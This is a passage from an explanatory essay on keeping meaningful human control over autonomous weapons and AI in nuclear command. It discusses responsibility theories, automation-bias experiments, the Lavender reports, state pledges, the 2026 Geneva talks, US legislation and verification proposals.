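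Other safeguards work only when a person holds the power. A Roman dictator knew that he would soon be a private citizen among people he had commanded. A defense secretary who certifies an illegal strike can lose her job or go to prison, and that risk may make her examine the evidence more carefully. Punishing a program is pointless, so someone else has to face the penalty. A law could make a named minister personally answerable for each renewal and give an official outside her control the power to shut the system down. That official would also have to notice when the danger had passed. Cincinnatus could see that he had won, but a program with a 30-day code would keep monitoring for an attack until day 30 unless someone had trained it to detect the end of the emergency.

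Most of these safeguards suit powers that a government uses repeatedly, such as detention, rule by decree or an automatic quarantine, because there is time to notice abuse and stop it. A lethal system that held valid authority for only one minute could destroy the city, so a six-month limit or an inquiry would come too late. Only safeguards that apply before the system acts could still protect the residents, namely control over who may switch it on and whether it is connected to weapons.

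## What human control requires and what states have promised

When governments promise to limit automated killing, they usually promise to keep a human in control. That promise could be met by a president who questions the evidence for an hour or by a tired lieutenant who approves whatever comes up on a screen. Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many diplomats adopted the phrase. Roughly, it means that a person understands the situation, has the time and power to refuse, and can be held responsible for the result. States have not agreed on how much time or understanding is enough.

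### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and what its effects might be, and to appreciate that others may hold her responsible for them.

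Both conditions are adapted from a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, a driver controls a turn if it comes from her own way of deciding and she would have steered differently given a good reason, such as a child in the road.

These conditions don't require a person to approve each act. A ship's defensive gun comes close to meeting both, even though no one approves its individual shots. It mostly does what the crew wants, which is to hit incoming missiles and leave everything else alone, and the captain who switches it on knows its limits.

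The city system does badly on tracking. If the army had sealed every road an hour before the alarm, the designers would see a strong reason to hold back, but the system would order the strike anyway because it reads only germ sensors. It does better on tracing, as long as the ministers who approved the 90% threshold understood what it meant. A language model could read the army's report and might take the sealed roads into account. But nobody can reliably predict when it would, so improving tracking this way may make tracing worse.

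Whether someone has meaningful control over a system also depends on whose reasons count as relevant. If only the reasons of whoever runs the system count, a dictator whose software kills exactly the opponents he wants dead has meaningful control over it. A killing can still be wrong when such control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for it.

### Twenty seconds to approve

In *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024), Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on some targets in Gaza, mainly to check that the person the software had picked was a man. His sources said the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined targets independently.

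Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve or refuse a strike, and her screen displays a name, a photograph, an address and a score of 90%. The strike can't go ahead without her approval, so she is in the loop. But she improves the tracking only as far as she can notice reasons to refuse in that time. She might see that the photograph is of a child, but she could not find out that the target had lent his phone to his brother, or that another family had moved into the house the night before.

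To satisfy the tracing condition, she needs to know when the software tends to be wrong, not just that it is usually right. The commander who set the pace may satisfy it better than she does if he knew the error rate and chose 20 seconds anyway.

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation can approve 180 an hour. If a real check takes ten minutes, she can do only six an hour, and the same workload needs 30 officers. An army that wants both speed and control therefore has to hire many more people or accept fewer strikes. It also has to make it safe for officers to reject recommendations, because those who must justify every rejection in writing, but no approvals, will soon learn to approve.

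### Random advice about killing

Even with more time, people may defer to a machine whose advice has no basis. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images with symbols that marked enemies and civilians. They then saw one of the images without its symbol, identified it as enemy or civilian, and heard a robot agree or disagree. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

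The robot's responses were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification about 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and about 67% in the second (423 participants), and their accuracy fell considerably as a result. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong and had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage drone strikes do. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, although people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more.

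Deferring to a second opinion is reasonable when you have barely seen the evidence, and the participants could not find out that the robot was guessing. They were also not trained officers, and they knew nobody would die. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people defer when uncertain than that soldiers would do so two-thirds of the time.

Even if officers gave way somewhat less often, human approval would be a much weaker safeguard. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an officer working alone would notice 70 of the errors. If she gives way in 60% of those disagreements, she stops only 28 of the mistaken strikes, and 72 go ahead. The earlier estimate that a program and an official together would approve only one false alarm in 400 assumed that the official never gives way.

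In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse at catching errors.

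In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues studied military cadets who played drone operators. An AI adviser, either aggressive or cautious, influenced the cadets' decisions about attacks that risked killing civilians. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either version.

### The moral crumple zone

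A military court might still hold such an officer fully responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation that built it.

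One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. They made serious mistakes, and much of the coverage blamed them for the crash.

A self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, since watching the road was her job, but people do that job badly because it is very hard to stay alert for hours when nothing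 happens.

The officer with 20 seconds could easily end up in the same position. After a wrong strike, the log would contain her name and the time she pressed the button, and her superiors could truthfully say that a human had approved it. The tracing condition is useful here because it requires a person who understood the system, which a name in a log doesn't establish. Investigators applying it would also have to ask who set the 20-second limit.

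### The nuclear pledges

Since 2022, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made some statement in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, but their wording differs in important ways. Kimball (2026) collected several of the texts in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to Nobel laureates in July.

| Date | Who | Central wording | Force |
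|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, in each side's account of the meeting |
| December 2024 | United States, in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI must not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
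| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | Command systems must not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" | Not binding |
| 2026 | Russia, in a report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | National policy |
| 2026 | United States, in a similar report | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | National policy |
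| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Spoken account by an American minister |

Whether a pledge permits the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed depends on its wording. They say the president would have made the decision in advance, so they could claim that the mode keeps "human control over the decision", as Biden and Xi promised. It is harder to reconcile with the General Assembly's text, because software would start the process on the day. The American report of 2026 appears to rule it out by promising a human in the loop in all cases. The Soviet dead hand, with its crew in a bunker, would probably satisfy most of the pledges.

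The pledges also differ over AI that only advises. Biden and Xi covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American statute covers carrying out that decision. France, Britain and the United States went further in 2022 by promising human control over actions critical to "informing" the decision as well. According to Kimball, a 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI repeated that promise, but the published version omits it.

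AI is already used in the work surrounding these decisions. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM’s mission" because they help to analyse vast streams of data. This is consistent with the promise to keep a human in the loop, but it makes the quality of the information that person receives more important than their presence.

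The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will maintain both, though such resolutions are not binding.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, list France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, Britain and the United States complained that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan objected that the text covered too few of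 the risks and overlooked differences in how states manage their weapons and what they disclose about them.

The United States voted against the resolution but promised much the same thing in its own report a few months later, so a vote against it does not mean that these governments want machines to launch missiles. The promise differs from the resolution because a state can rewrite its own policy without asking anyone. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers opposed even a non-binding text because it might create expectations about how they should behave.

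Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that in November 2025 the United States also voted against a broader resolution covering military AI beyond nuclear weapons. A UN committee approved it by 166 votes to 5. The American delegation said the resolution risked "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend.

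Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

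If the agreement covers every military decision, it includes the ship's gun, which neither country's navy is likely to give up. If it covers only major actions, someone has to define "major". "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since the officer with 20 seconds is certainly involved but may not have control.

VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but Anews, a Turkish news site, describes it as reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". An unwritten understanding can still help, because two leaders who have discussed the danger may be slower to assume the worst in a crisis. But their successors, and the officers who write the rules, have no text to follow.

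### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In the same week, 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were deciding in Geneva whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and its members review its rules every five years. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

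The conference ended on 21 November. According to a second report by Anews, the states gave a group of government experts two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

The United States had asked for even less. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Newsweek, describes an American working paper of 4 November that proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. The paper gave several reasons:

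- The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons.
- States can adopt voluntary rules faster, and update them as the technology changes.
- A treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it.
- Nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and some autonomous functions may reduce the danger to civilians.

The last point resembles Arkin's argument and could be true of particular weapons. It is a better argument against a total ban than against the mix of bans and limits that most treaty supporters want. The point about ratification applies to nearly every arms treaty.

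Russia resisted more actively. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia's representative at the June meeting was adamantly against any binding measures. In November, Russia's procedural objections forced several formal sessions to be cancelled, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation had sought a statement everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian's account, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. It had reported in September that American and Russian delegates had removed from a draft the requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

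More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a treaty within a year, and China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were prepared to support one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that after more than a decade of talks, experts had already identified the elements of a treaty. The groups wanted one year of negotiations on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

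The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrictions on all others. A ban on targeting people would probably rule out the city system's weapon if it applied. But the convention covers armed conflict, and a government that destroyed its own city to stop an outbreak could argue that it was not in one.

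Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a result again in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs. That would probably produce stronger rules, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

### American rules in transition

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is under revision. President Trump ordered the update on 5 June 2026, and it was due by 3 September. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the latest version the department is known to have published, though the department may have issued a revision since.

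The same order required the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that a rushed update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would reduce the risk if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

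Congress has been trying to put the directive's main ideas into law, which would make them harder to drop. On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. The legislative tracker wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish requirements for human judgment* (2026) records its referral to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require "ultimate human responsibility", which *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, published by the senator's office, defines as ensuring that commanders and operators can "understand, supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force" and comply with the law.

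The "or" in that definition allows a weak reading, under which a system with an off switch might comply even if its operator doesn't understand its behaviour. On a stronger reading, the definition guards against the moral crumple zone because it ties responsibility to things a person has to be able to do.

An officer who has never assessed a target without software is poorly prepared to overrule it. Kelly's second bill, with the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding soldiers' skills and how to preserve their independent judgement.

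In June the committee included much of Kelly's bill in its draft of the annual defence act. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, manual backup controls, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The military would also keep a central record of failures and near misses. These records would make tracing easier, but none of the requirements sets a minimum time for a decision.

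The draft would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which is firmer than the policy statement in the 2025 act. Liang notes that the draft doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill would ban this, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

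The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and his objections to the war with Iran. They say his provision would in effect override any attempt by the Pentagon to remove people from these decisions, but only if it survives the legislative process. The draft is not binding until both houses pass it and the president signs it.

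Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, and it is due to begin work in late 2027. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that an interim effort, Project Agincourt, will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop systems quickly, and that the military will test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

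Combat is a demanding test, and Ukraine's experience suggests that weapons that cannot adapt quickly soon become useless. But testing in combat also means finding some errors only after they have killed people. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its main operational testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against an enemy who adapts.

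### Why a promise about software is hard to check

A promise to keep humans in control of launches is harder to verify than a limit on missile numbers. Satellites can count missile silos, and American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for decades, but no satellite can detect whether a person has to approve a launch. A missile ordered by a computer looks the same on radar as one ordered by a president. Other states might discover a breach only after the launch that the promise was supposed to prevent.

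Nuclear-armed states also have reason to keep their command systems secret, since revealing how they work would help an enemy attack them. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has some incentive to cheat by promising human control while secretly building an automatic backup.

Several proposals would make a promise more reliable even though nobody could fully verify it.

**Separated networks.** Kimball wants AI that helps with early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch systems, so that a person would have to carry any warning between them. This separation would have stopped a program from acting directly on the false messages of June 1980, though a president could still believe a false warning. It is also easier to inspect than software because engineers can trace cables, although they might miss a hidden radio link. However, Kimball says the Pentagon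 plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which would create more connections to check.

American missile crews already work in pairs, and a similar rule could require two people to approve a machine's recommendation. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simulated cockpit. Pairs were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction, even when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias reduced those errors but did not help people notice problems the automation had failed to report.

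The second person should assess the raw data without ever seeing the machine's recommendation. Recording an opinion before seeing it would not be enough, because Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their minds. A disagreement should stop the order until someone has resolved it, though that would sometimes delay a justified response.

**Shared definitions.** Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has urged China and the United States to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. He worries that both could use the same words to justify very different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Definitions cause trouble even within one country, and Tan notes that Americans routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" weapons. A numerical definition, such as one that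 sets a minimum time for review, would be easier to test in a joint exercise than the word "meaningful".

Jiang also proposes that neither country let AI attack the other's nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would require a human to initiate any AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems. The victim of such an attack might have only minutes to determine whether it was deliberate, and might reasonably fear that missiles would follow. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

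**Regular reports.** Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states report to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in their command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks. The fail-safe reviews already described could supply much of the material. States would leave out anything sensitive and could lie about the rest, but a government that has to describe its safeguards every year may notice if they are missing.

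**Hotlines.** Jiang wants a dedicated military line on which one government could tell the other that an AI system had malfunctioned, or that it was still investigating, before either treated the incident as an attack. Neither government would need access to the other's software, but someone would have to answer the call. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that Chinese officials will not talk until their top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days, far longer than a missile takes to reach its target.
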